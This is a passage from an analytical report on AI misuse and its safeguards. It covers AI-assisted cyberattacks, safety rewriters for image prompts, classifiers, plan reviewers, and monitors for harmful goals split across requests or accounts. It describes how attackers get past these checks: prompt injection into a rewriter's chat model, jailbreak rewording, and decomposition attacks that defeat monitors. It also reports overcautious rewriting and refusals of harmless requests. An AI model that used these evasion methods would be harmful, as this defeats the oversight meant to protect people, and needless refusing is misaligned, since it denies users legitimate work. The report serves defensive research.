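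The same report describes a suspected China-linked attacker using two agent frameworks against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The operator chose the targets, and the agents switched between existing scanning tools and checked possible weaknesses with little supervision. Google doesn't report whether any intrusion succeeded.

Google also analyzed PROMPTSPY, Android malware that uses an AI planner to control the victim's phone. The malware sends a description of the screen and a goal to a Gemini model, which returns actions such as taps and swipes. Earlier Android malware relied much more on a person to control the phone. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its app store. Attackers still used AI most often for ordinary research and troubleshooting.

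OpenAI offers less evidence on this point. Its October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covers two influence operations and no intrusions. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Exec Tells People to Expect Routine AI-Driven Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, warned in August that people should prepare for routine AI-related cyberattacks. His warning is a forecast and doesn't distinguish between skilled and unskilled attackers.

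The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what models can do. It found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled in 4.7 months, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. At that rate, the length would grow almost sixfold in a year. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* adds that current models can carry out increasingly complex chains of attack by themselves. AISI used the same abilities to look for mistakes in its own cloud systems, so they help defenders too.

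### Tests with and without AI

AISI also commissioned the most direct test of whether AI helps novices. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 157 participants, run for the research organization RAND between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use leading chatbots of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants attempted three chains of tasks, each representing a complete attack.

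On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the estimated effects on completing a whole chain weren't statistically significant.

AI may have had an effect even though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Suppose that each group had 39 novices and that AI raised the completion rate from 20% to 38%. The 18-point difference is real, but the other numbers are invented for illustration. The 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 38, so a trial of this size couldn't rule out either no effect or a large one.

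Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them basic skills, motivation or both, and helped them less with later steps. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences weren't statistically significant. Half of the people with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up messages, so refusals seriously slowed about a fifth of the AI group.

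The participants in the earlier trial had eight hours, used chatbots, and had to carry out the advice themselves. In a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for a total cost of less than $20. The prompts required no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person helped only when a process got stuck.

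This suggests that an agent can replace much of the skill that a chatbot's user still needs. But both the model and the way of using it had changed since the trial, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the planning contributed. Giving people Opus 4.6 as an ordinary chatbot would help separate the two effects. The follow-up also had no novice participants, and at least once a model saved time by building on a previous model's progress.

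The challenges had known solutions and no defenders trying to stop the attack. Sperisen and colleagues say it is reasonable to assume that unskilled people will very soon be able to exploit many unpatched systems, if they can't already. The FortiGate campaign makes this fairly believable for careless organizations, but neither result provides much evidence about well-defended ones.

NeuroGrid, a three-day hacking competition, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams on up to 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the AI teams completed challenges at a significantly higher rate. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that experienced teams made large gains while less skilled teams had weaker outcomes. These results are harder to use because teams had registered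 as one type or the other, so the AI teams may have differed from the rest in more than their tools.

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled comparison among security testers with some experience. They formed 20 matched pairs and randomly gave one member of each pair access to Claude Code, running a DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours to find weaknesses in an identical practice network. The testers with AI found more genuine weaknesses and found them on more machines. More of them also got results on the internal machines that outsiders couldn't reach directly.

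When the same agent worked alone for the same length of time, it failed to gain a foothold on any internal machine. This was only one run with one model, but it fits the idea that planners multiply their users' skill. Testers often redirected the agent, and some interventions helped it get further into the network. Testers using the same AI tended to converge on similar attack paths, and the highest individual score went to someone working without it.

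## Rewriters trained to remove harmful content

Planners and research agents mostly make harmful requests more dangerous, but a rewriter can also make them safer. DALL·E 3's rewriter did this by removing the names of public figures. Researchers have since built rewriters solely to remove harmful content from image prompts, so that when they work well, the user gets a harmless picture instead of a refusal.

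### POSI: learning from cleaned-up prompts

*Universal Prompt Optimizer for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes POSI, a rewriter trained in two stages. The training prompts came from I2P, a public collection of about 4,700 real users' prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote clean versions of 3,390 of these prompts, and a small language model learned to imitate the clean versions.

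In the second stage, the small model rewrote 842 other prompts, and Stable Diffusion drew ten pictures for each. The model then learned to maximize this reward:

reward = 5 × (1 − f) + min(0.31, c) − penalty

Here f is a classifier's estimate of the chance that the picture is inappropriate, and c is the CLIP similarity between the picture and the rewritten prompt. The penalty grows as the model moves away from what it learned in the first stage.

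On 300 other I2P prompts, POSI cut the share of inappropriate pictures from 49% to 24%. The first stage alone, which trained it to imitate GPT-3.5, cut the share to 38%, so rewarding safe pictures had a larger effect. On 30 prompts designed to provoke harmful pictures, POSI cut the share from 72% to 26%.

Wu and colleagues compared POSI with methods that change how the image model works. Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the image away from unsafe content during generation, had an unsafe image rate of 18% on the I2P prompts at its strongest setting. Erased Stable Diffusion, which retrains the model to forget certain concepts, had a rate of 24%. Adding POSI to the strongest steering lowered the rate to 11%, so POSI was more useful as an addition than as a replacement.

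The starting figure of 49% probably exaggerates the problem, because the scoring counted exposed armpits and bellies as inappropriate. With a different classifier, the share fell from 25% to 13%, a similar proportional drop. Rewriting the prompts also lost some of their original meaning. Adding POSI to the steering methods reduced the match between the pictures and the users' original prompts by an average of 12%.

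They also wrote 20 prompts that both DALL·E 3 and Midjourney refused. After POSI rewrote them, DALL·E 3 drew pictures for 18 and Midjourney for 19. A jailbreak tool could produce the same numbers, so the result is reassuring only if the pictures were harmless. Wu and colleagues say the pictures were less inappropriate, but support this with case studies rather than scores.

### Iterative Prompt Refinement: checking the picture first

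A rewriter that takes only text as input can't determine what the image model will draw. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (Jeon, Oh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a text-only rewriter added "scenic" and "stylish" to a prompt for a swimwear photo that was already safe.

IPR, the paper's own system, generates a picture from the user's prompt and passes both to a vision-language model, which can process text and images. The model either keeps the picture or writes a new prompt, for up to three rounds. In each round it receives the original prompt and the latest picture, but none of the earlier attempts.

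For training, the researchers paired the same 3,390 I2P prompts with pictures from Stable Diffusion, and GPT-4.1 decided whether to keep each picture or rewrite its prompt. Reinforcement learning followed, as with POSI. These are the results on the 300 test prompts:

| | Inappropriate pictures | Match with the original prompt | Prompts where the model kept a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion alone | 49% | Not given | – |
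| POSI | 24% | 0.230 | – |
| IPR, small model, 1 round | 18% | 0.233 | 7.9% |
| IPR, small model, 3 rounds | 13% | 0.212 | 14.8% |
| IPR, larger model, 1 round | 19% | 0.245 | 36.8% |
| IPR, larger model, 3 rounds | 16% | 0.239 | 89.0% |

One round of IPR beat POSI on safety and preserved the meaning about as well. Further rounds made the pictures safer but moved them further from the request. When the researchers added each system to the strongest steering setting, IPR reached 10% after three rounds and POSI reached 11%, so IPR's use of the picture made little difference there.

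About half of Stable Diffusion's original pictures had passed the classifiers, but the small model kept only 7.9% of them in the first round. It may have learned from its training data to rewrite almost everything, since GPT-4.1's instructions described it as an "extremely conservative content safety model with zero tolerance".

Checking pictures can also improve ordinary rewriting. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) describes a model that finds mistakes in a picture, such as floating objects, and corrects the prompt. The model then checks that a second picture fixes the mistakes and still matches the original request.

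### VALOR: rewriting only what looks unsafe

VALOR, from Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, uses an ordinary chat model as its rewriter, with no extra training. It first checks each prompt for four kinds of problem:

- banned words
- a meaning close to that of known unsafe phrases
- an act that is inappropriate in a particular place, such as pole dancing in a parliament
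- a prohibition that the image model may ignore, since "naked running is forbidden" can produce a picture of naked running

If a prompt passes, VALOR doesn't change it. Otherwise the chat model rewrites it, following instructions that depend on the problem. If the resulting picture still looks unsafe, VALOR tries again with an added request for a safer style, such as an illustration.

The researchers compared VALOR with eight other methods, including steering and concept erasure. On 500 prompts from the web forum 4chan, VALOR raised the share of safe pictures from 83.2% with unprotected Stable Diffusion to 99.6%, the best result. On the sexual prompts in I2P, it raised the share from 67.9% to 92.7%, just behind the 92.9% of RECE, a concept-erasure method. On harmless captions from COCO, a large photo collection, the pictures matched the text as well with VALOR as without it.

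VALOR relies mostly on its checks to avoid treating harmless prompts as unsafe. On a set of prompts about behavior in sensitive places, the full system wrongly flagged 6.5% of the acceptable prompts and missed 11.2% of the unacceptable ones. A version that skipped the checks and rewrote everything missed none, but treated every acceptable prompt as unsafe. VALOR's accuracy also depends on the chat model it uses. With the smallest one, it missed about a third of the problem prompts in a test of ambiguous wording.

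### The cost to harmless prompts

The main tests of POSI and IPR used prompts that were likely to cause trouble. Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026), in *SPOT*, also ran all three rewriters on 3,000 harmless COCO captions. The table compares them with SPOT, the researchers' own rewriter:

| | Unsafe pictures from I2P prompts | Harmless captions left unchanged | Match between picture and harmless caption |
|---|---|---|---|
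| No rewriting | 36% | – | 33.42 |
| POSI | 15% | 25.9% | 28.49 |
| IPR | 8% | 54.9% | 30.10 |
| VALOR | 18% | 92.4% | 33.28 |
| SPOT | 6% | 97.7% | 33.36 |

VALOR changed far fewer harmless captions than POSI and IPR did, but it let through more unsafe pictures. If 100 of 10,000 requests were harmful and the rest resembled these captions, VALOR would still rewrite about 750 harmless requests, while POSI would rewrite more than 7,300.

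SPOT has a chat model propose several rewrites, picks one that seems both safe and close to the original, and checks the finished picture. It did best on every measure in the table, but an independent test would be more convincing. In 3.6% of cases, no picture passed the check within the allowed attempts, and SPOT returned the last one anyway, though a commercial product could refuse instead.

### Weighing safety against meaning

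A reward for a safety rewriter has to balance two goals. Jeon and colleagues used

R = S + β × A

where S is the safety of the picture, A is how well it matches the user's original prompt, and β is the weight given to that match.

Suppose someone asks for a realistic picture of a battlefield after the fighting. With invented scores, three possible prompts compare like this:

| Prompt sent to the image model | S | A | R if β = 0.2 | R if β = 1 | R if β = 3 |
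|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.30 | **3.30** |
| Medics bandaging soldiers | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.94 | **1.50** | 2.90 |
| An empty field at sunset | 1.0 | 0.2 | **1.04** | 1.20 | 1.60 |

When β is below 0.4, the rewriter selects the empty field, which is safe but almost useless to the user. Between 0.4 and about 1.67, it selects the medics, and above that it leaves the gory prompt unchanged.

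IPR's training also included a bonus of 0.3 for keeping a picture, to discourage unnecessary edits, but this bonus can let some harmful prompts through. If β is 1 in this example, the version with medics scores only 0.2 higher than the original, so the bonus would lead the rewriter to keep the gory picture.

POSI's reward puts very little weight on meaning. Dividing the reward by 5 to match the formula gives β = 0.2, the value that produced the empty field. POSI also compares the picture with the rewritten prompt instead of the original, so a picture of an empty field matches a prompt for an empty field, whatever the user asked for. Only the penalty for moving away from the first stage discourages such rewrites. Wu and colleagues explain that the rewrites stayed close to the originals early in training, and that comparing the picture with the rewritten prompt made training more stable. This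 comparison may still help explain why POSI changed so many harmless captions.

Some change is unavoidable when a prompt is unsafe. Lee and colleagues prove that

D ≥ u − u′

where u is the average risk score of the pictures from the original prompt, and u′ is the score after the intervention. D is the total variation distance, which measures how much the range of likely pictures has changed, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If a prompt produces an unsafe picture 60% of the time and a rewriter cuts that to 10%, D must be at least 0.5. For a harmless prompt u is already close to zero, so the formula requires almost no change. The thousands of unnecessary rewrites in the example above are therefore mistakes, not a necessary price of safety.

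### Silent rewriting or refusal

Unlike a refusal, a silent rewrite may give users something they didn't ask for without telling them. *OVERT* provides some evidence of how often this could happen. Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote harmless prompts that image models often refused, and people judged whether the rewrites kept the original meaning. They judged that 44.0% did in the illegal activities category, which included prompts such as a smuggling scene for a video game, and 66.2% did in the sexual content category.

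The table combines these figures with the refusal rates for DALL·E 3's web version. It assumes that every picture from an original prompt showed what the user wanted, and that rewrites that changed the meaning were just as likely to be refused as other rewrites.

| | Picture as requested | Picture of something else | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activities, original prompts | 26.0% | 0% | 74.0% |
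| Illegal activities, rewritten prompts | 42.7% | 54.3% | 3.0% |
| Sexual content, original prompts | 63.5% | 0% | 36.5% |
| Sexual content, rewritten prompts | 61.6% | 31.4% | 7.0% |

For illegal activities, rewriting helped more people get the right picture, but even more got the wrong one. For sexual content, it mostly replaced refusals with wrong pictures. Rewriting only after a refusal would avoid some of this damage.

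Silent rewriting is worse than refusal when it removes the point of the request. VALOR's test prompts include material for Holocaust education and warnings about drug abuse, where a picture without the disturbing subject could be useless or misleading. The user might keep rephrasing the request without knowing why it fails, or publish the picture without noticing what is missing. Users can't report these changes because they don't see them, which is also true of hidden search queries. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the meaning may conflict with the safety target when the unsafe content is inseparable from the main idea.

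Rewriting is easier to justify when the harm is accidental. One I2P user asked for an actress in the style of Petrov-Vodkin's painting *Bathing of a Red Horse*, and Stable Diffusion produced an inappropriate picture. POSI rewrote the prompt to request a serene moment in the same style. A refusal would have left this person with no picture and probably no idea what was wrong. Zhao and colleagues, who developed VALOR, argue that people expect help with creative requests, including ones about bodies or emotions, instead of blanket refusals. A safe partial answer probably serves most such users better than a refusal, and someone who wanted the harmful picture still doesn't get it.

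Much of the objection is that the rewriter changes prompts without telling users. A product could show the new prompt and explain that it had removed something, and the user could then accept the picture or use another product. None of these papers measured which approach users prefer.

### Attackers who adapt

Wu and colleagues tested POSI on fixed sets of prompts. Jeon and colleagues tried IPR on real jailbreak prompts with DALL·E 3, but presented the results only as examples. VALOR removed 98% to 100% of the harmful content from prompts produced by four known attack methods, according to an automated detector. Four attack methods raised SPOT's share of unsafe pictures from 4% to at most 6%.

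None of the papers describes an attacker who studied the rewriter's output and revised the prompt to beat that system. The results are therefore weak evidence of how these rewriters would perform against a persistent attacker, especially since searching with feedback worked much better than a single rewording against two of the three Claude models in Franco's tests.

Users can also address the rewriter directly. *OVERT* began its prompts by telling DALL·E 3 not to add detail, and the image-copying experiments used a similar instruction, which partly worked. VALOR places the user's prompt in a message to its chat model, so an attacker could try to give that model instructions too.

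### Changing the image model instead

Several methods from 2026 act inside the image model, partly because editing the text can miss what a prompt implies. *DTVI* (2026) gives the example of a request for a woman in a Renaissance style, which doesn't mention nudity but may still produce it. The method adjusts the model's internal representation of the text, then suppresses unsafe visual features as the picture forms. *GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) repairs the picture during generation and keeps a repair only if the result is safer and still fits the prompt.

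*Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) pairs harmful prompts with clean ones, much as POSI does, but discards any pair in which the clean prompt changes the main meaning. It uses the pairs only to work out how to steer the model, so it doesn't need to rewrite users' prompts.

*InGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, describes a safety system tested on five open image models. The system blocks the worst prompts, edits the numerical representation of moderately risky ones, and checks the picture about halfway through generation. On 10,000 test prompts, it raised the share of safe outcomes from 44–57% to about 98–99%. Conventional filters before and after the image model were nearly as safe, but they blocked 9.3% to 10.6% of harmless requests, while the *InGuard* system blocked or noticeably altered 2.6% to 4.5%.

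The edits themselves were much less reliable. When a risky prompt had originally produced an unsafe picture, editing the prompt made the picture safe only 30% to 68% of the time, depending on the model. The overall safety rate counts a blocked request as safe, so refusals still account for much of that rate. *InGuard* leaves stronger protection against adversarial rewriting to future work.

Working inside the model isn't automatically better. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, SAFREE, which works this way, produced unsafe pictures for 9% of the I2P prompts, slightly more than IPR and SPOT. Its pictures matched harmless captions better than IPR's but worse than SPOT's. Internal methods need access to the image model's internals, which a company renting the model from another firm usually doesn't have. They also make silent changes harder to explain, because a user can read a rewritten prompt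 but not an edited list of numbers.

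## Where controls on a rewriting component can go

A company can make a rewriter safer by training it to remove harmful content, or it can leave the rewriter unchanged and put controls around it. In the earlier example, a person wants to pass off supermarket tomatoes as homegrown at a village show. Their request goes to a rewriter, perhaps to a planner, and then to the target model, which produces an answer. The table shows where the company could intervene. "Tested" means that a study measured the control, though rarely on a rewriter, and "proposal" means that the control is supported mainly by argument.

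| Point in the pipeline | Control | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The rewriter receives the request | It refuses harmful requests | Tested in 2023 |
| The rewriter writes a new prompt | It clarifies but adds no harmful specifics | Proposal |
| The new prompt moves on | The original goes with it | Part of some 2026 research systems, not tested separately |
| Before the user sees an answer | A filter checks both texts | Proposal, with a related test in 2026 |
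| Before an agent acts | A second model reviews the plan | Tested in 2026 |
| Before the user gets the result | A filter checks the output | Tested in 2026 |
| Afterwards | The company logs both texts together | Proposal |
| Across many requests | A monitor looks for split-up goals | Tested in 2026 |
| Before an optimizer returns a prompt | The service limits which scores it will pursue | Proposal |

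### Refusing, or clarifying without adding

When the rewriter refuses a request, none of the later steps need to run. This works best on openly harmful requests. In OpenAI's hardest test of DALL·E 3's public-figure rules, the image component refused nearly as many prompts as ChatGPT had, so ChatGPT had let many through. Refusing takes almost no extra computation because the rewriter is already running, but each mistaken refusal leaves a user without an answer. Refusals at this stage can't stop harm that first appears later, in a search result or a finished picture, and anyone who can call the target model directly avoids the rewriter.

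A rule could limit the changes a rewriter makes to requests it doesn't refuse. The rewriter could be allowed to fix grammar, resolve an ambiguity or specify a format, but not to supply the materials, quantities or methods that a harmful request lacks. *Boogu-Image-0.1* describes a similar principle, that a rewriter should be "a translator, not an enhancer". But the paper adopts this principle to keep pictures faithful to the user's intent and doesn't measure its effect on misuse.

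Such a rule would block the kind of help a novice needs most. However, rewriters may not often make prompts more harmful without being asked. Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, considered whether newer image generators built on language models make unsafe prompts more toxic when rephrasing them, and thought it unlikely.

Their main results suggest a bigger problem with the rule, which is that clarity alone can increase harm. They gave seven image models 50 unsafe prompts with complicated wording. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced damaged pictures, with garbled shapes or stray text, 80% of the time. The rate was almost as high for harmless versions of the same prompts, at 75.5%, so the model was failing to interpret the wording rather than avoiding the content. For each of the five generators built on language models, at most 4.5% of the pictures from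 the unsafe prompts were damaged. A rewriter that only put such prompts into plain language might therefore turn many failures into harmful pictures. Leng and colleagues didn't test a rewriter, but their results suggest that a clarify-only rule needs a refusal or a filter alongside it.

The rule would also make the rewriter somewhat less helpful to ordinary users with vague requests. And the rewriter would have to detect harmful details to leave them out, which is probably about as hard as detecting the harmful request itself.

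### Keeping the original and checking both texts

The rewriter may turn the tomato request into a neutral question about how shop-bought and homegrown tomatoes differ. A filter that checks only the rewrite will probably pass it, because only the original mentioned cheating. If the filter checks only the original, it will miss anything the rewriter adds, such as a sexualized figure in an innocent scene. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that filters and image generators interpret the same prompt differently, so a filter may still miss a problem in the text it checks.

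Reading the two texts separately can also miss harm that appears only when they are combined. In *SafeGen-Bench*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in video generators that take a starting picture and a line of text. They built 392 pairs in which the picture and the text each looked harmless but together asked for a harmful video. Filters that checked only the picture or only the text failed 80% of the time across seven of the ten harm categories.

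The closest test for language models is Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which compared a pair of classifiers, one for the prompt and one for the answer, with a single classifier that read the answer alongside the prompt. Red teamers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries against the pair and 2 in 226,000 against the single classifier, less than half the rate.

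With so few failures, chance could easily explain the difference. But a later system that also read prompts and answers together had 5 failures in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as the single classifier, which makes the improvement more believable. The single classifier cost about 50% more to run than the pair. The tests covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they paired a prompt with an answer rather than an original prompt with its rewrite.

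A company can also pass the original request to later stages, because the rewrite may no longer show its purpose. In *OSGuard* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer, the checker receives the original instruction, the current screen and the proposed action. It then allows the action or blocks it as unsafe or unrelated to the instruction. The checker in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) receives the original request, up to 20 earlier steps and the full details of the proposed action. If the checker crashes or takes too long, the system blocks the action.

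Neither design shows how much the original request contributes. The best reason to expect a benefit from passing it on is the earlier finding that neutralizing the action in a harmful request changed how often agents opened a web page. But passing on the original gives each model more text to process, and it may include text meant to manipulate the target model that the rewriter would have removed. The software should therefore mark where the user's text begins and ends.

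Some rewriters already check their own output. VALOR, from Zhao and colleagues, uses a rewrite only after it passes a second safety check. A stricter version would compare the rewrite with the original prompt and examine only the details the rewriter added. This could take little computation, but nobody seems to have measured how well it works.

### How many false alarms to expect

Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful, and a check catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It catches 90 harmful requests and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct.

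A company that checks both the original and the rewrite could act when both checks flag a request, or when at least one does. If each check catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others, and the checks are independent, requiring both flags catches 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of the others. Acting on either flag catches 99% of harmful requests, since both checks must miss one for it to get through, but raises nearly twice as many false alarms as a single check.

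A check on a prompt and a check on its rewrite are not independent, because most of the rewrite comes from the prompt. Someone who asks how to kill the aphids on their tomatoes may trigger both checks with the word "kill". A harmful request in innocent language will often produce an innocent-looking rewrite, so both checks may miss it. Companies may also use the same classifier for both texts, which would give both checks the same weaknesses.

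If each check raises an alarm with probability p, and the correlation between their results is ρ, the chance that both raise one is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

A correlation of 0 means that the results are independent, and 1 means that they always match. The last two rows of the table use an invented correlation of 0.5 for both harmful and harmless requests:

| Rule | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
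|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 90 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Both agree, independent | 81 | About 100 | 45% |
| Either one, independent | 99 | About 19,900 | 0.5% |
| Both agree, correlation 0.5 | 86 | About 5,050 | 1.7% |
| Either one, correlation 0.5 | 95 | About 14,950 | 0.6% |

With the correlation, requiring the checks to agree produces about 50 times as many false alarms as it would if they were independent. A company that assumed independence would need far more reviewers than it planned for.

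A second check is more useful when it draws on different evidence from the first, such as the finished image or an agent's next action. Cunningham and colleagues used a very small classifier that reads the target model's internal activity and needs almost no extra computation. It seemed to detect different things from an ordinary classifier that read the text, and the two worked better together than either did alone.

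They also made false alarms less disruptive by arranging the checks in stages. In one version, a classifier that needed little compute read everything and sent about 10% of the traffic to a better one. A false alarm at the first stage therefore used some extra compute but didn't cause a refusal.

The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for Anthropic's earlier version. That is 500 flags per million requests instead of 3,800. If those 500 included 90 of the 100 harmful requests in the example, 18% of the flags would be correct. In more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, no attack got the final system to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model.

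### Reviewing plans before they run

An agent's plan gives the company another chance to intervene before the agent acts. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2026) describes TRIAD, a system in which a second model reviews each step before the agent carries it out. The second model receives the user's task, the steps so far and the proposed action, and returns an instruction to proceed, refuse or revise the plan.

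Across four agents, TRIAD reduced the average harm score on a public set of harmful tasks from 47.8 to 13.1 out of 100. The score fell from 77.0 to 9.9 for the agent running on Qwen3-32B, but only from 21.7 to 13.7 for the one running on GPT-5.1. A company whose agent already refuses most harmful tasks can therefore expect a smaller gain.

The option to revise matters most when only part of a task is harmful, for example because an outsider has hidden instructions in it. Reviewers that can only allow or block often stop the harmless part too. When Sun and colleagues put an existing reviewer into TRIAD with the Qwen agent, the agent refused about 90% of such tasks and completed about 1%. With their own reviewer, it completed about 61%, but slightly more attacks succeeded. If the user's whole goal is harmful, refusing is enough.

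TRIAD makes agents slower because each review requires another run of the reviewing model, and each revision also requires another run of the agent. It reviews one step at a time, with only the earlier steps as context, so it may miss a step that is harmful only in combination with something the agent plans to do later.

*PlanGuard* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detectors work better when they read the whole plan, using 100 plans for household robots. Half were dangerous even though each step looked safe alone. For example, a robot might turn on a burner and then put napkins beside the stove. The paper's larger detector classified 56 plans correctly when it judged the steps separately and 67 when it read the whole plan. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed hazards and false alarms, rose from 57.7 to 72.7.

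Guessing would get about 50 right, so 67 is a modest result. The detector had also learned from complete plans, which probably gave reading the whole plan an advantage, and the hazards were accidents that nobody was trying to hide. Reading the whole plan saves money because the detector runs once instead of once per step. But many agents change their plans as they work, so a single review at the start would miss later additions.

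Fixed rules take even less compute because they don't need a model. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) recommends simple tests before an action, such as checking whether a file exists or a command has the right format. These tests can't stop a valid command that has a harmful effect, so they wouldn't stop the tomato cheat, whose agent only runs ordinary searches.

### Checking the result and keeping records

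A check on the finished output can catch harm from any earlier stage, including harm that the target model added, but it may still miss a lot. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared human ratings of 1,500 pictures from five open models with the results from automated moderation tools. When the tools flagged a picture, they were usually right, but they missed a large share of the harmful pictures and were especially poor at recognizing stereotypes and hate speech.

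OpenAI's filters for ChatGPT Images 2.0 caught most forbidden pictures, so a commercial system may do considerably better. However, the two results aren't directly comparable because a model judged those pictures.

An agent's final answer may not show what happened earlier in the run. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes a check that reads the whole run just before the agent delivers its reply. It could detect that the tomato report began as a request for help with cheating, and it can withhold the report. But it can't take back an email that the agent sent ten steps earlier, so agents with tools also need a check before each risky action.

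One proposed control is to log each original request together with its rewrite. This wouldn't stop the first harmful answer, but it would help a company find out which component caused the harm, which the complaints about Copilot Designer couldn't show. It would also reveal people whose harmful requests the rewriter keeps cleaning up.

The main drawback of keeping logs is the risk to privacy, since people put medical, legal and personal details in their requests. A company could limit this risk by deleting most logs quickly and keeping the flagged ones longer, but it would then lose its records of the early steps of any attack it recognized late.

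### Harmful goals split across requests

All the controls so far work on one request or one agent run, but someone can divide a harmful goal into several requests that each look acceptable. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes a defense that keeps a record of each account's requests and answers and blocks the account once there is enough evidence of misuse. It also notes that people can evade this defense by changing accounts.

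Even within one conversation, it is difficult to flag an attack at the right time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 versions of a monitor on simulated conversations with agents. With false alarms limited to 10%, most versions flagged 78% to 96% of the split-up attacks at some point. But even the best version raised its first flag between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal in only about half of the attacks.

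Nearly all the other flags came too early. Blocking the conversation at that point would still have prevented the harm, so the 50% figure understates how well the monitors protected against it. But many of the early flags were on preparatory steps that didn't directly cause harm, and those steps would be weak grounds for suspending someone's account.

The monitors also flagged test conversations in which the agent refused at the point where it would otherwise have taken its first harmful step. With most of the models tested, the versions meant to judge the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations. The false-alarm limit of 10% is also high, and would mean about 100,000 false alarms in the earlier example. A single model wrote nearly all of the test material, so real conversations could give different results.

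*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for attacks spread across accounts. The system gives each conversation a suspicion score and groups similar conversations from different users. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the worst examples together. About 99% of the traffic skips this last step, so most users notice little delay.

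With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 65.8% of the attacks and refused 1.47% of the harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false-alarm rate. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 81% to 87%. Real services probably have far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. Brown and colleagues found that the system's advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew, and they write that their method "does not solve" the problem.

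*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, with 91 harmful tasks that an attacker could divide into acceptable pieces and 11,393 harmless requests for the same kinds of pieces. The defenses were allowed to block at most 1% of these harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

None of the ten defenses stopped the attacks within those limits. On kinds of task new to the defenses, at least 99% of the attacks succeeded on the first attempt. Sun and colleagues also prove that no rule using only the service's own records can always tell one attacker from several strangers, because three accounts that ask for three pieces can look exactly the same in either case.

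The researchers assumed that the service had no way to link the attacker's accounts, so the result is less bleak than it sounds. Reliable identity checks or a cost for opening new accounts could help, but they would reduce privacy and keep some legitimate users out. Those drawbacks may be acceptable for the most dangerous subjects.

A harmful goal is much easier to detect when the company's own planner splits it up. The company has the original request and all the pieces in one place, so it can review them together without linking any accounts. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers' own software split up the goal, and Anthropic had to work it out from the pieces.

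### Limiting what an optimizer will pursue

A company that runs an optimizer for customers could reject scoring functions that reward forbidden content, or jobs in which most of the tasks are harmful requests. This would stop the simplest misuse of the service, but it would also block legitimate red teamers unless they had some way to prove who they were. It wouldn't affect people who run DSPy themselves.

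The service could test the finished prompt instead of only reading the score, because even a reasonable-sounding score can weaken a chatbot, as the correctness score did in the experiments on corrupted feedback. It would send the same harmful requests to the model with the old prompt and the new one, and withhold the new prompt if the model gave noticeably more harmful answers with it.

With 300 test requests, a rise as large as the one in those experiments, from 8% to 27%, would stand out. A rise from 7% to 10% could easily be chance, so the test would miss small changes unless the company used several thousand requests. Even the 300-request test would add 600 model runs and the work of judging the answers. This test is also a proposal, but it can catch accidents and tampering as well as deliberate misuse.

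### What companies document and what the rules require

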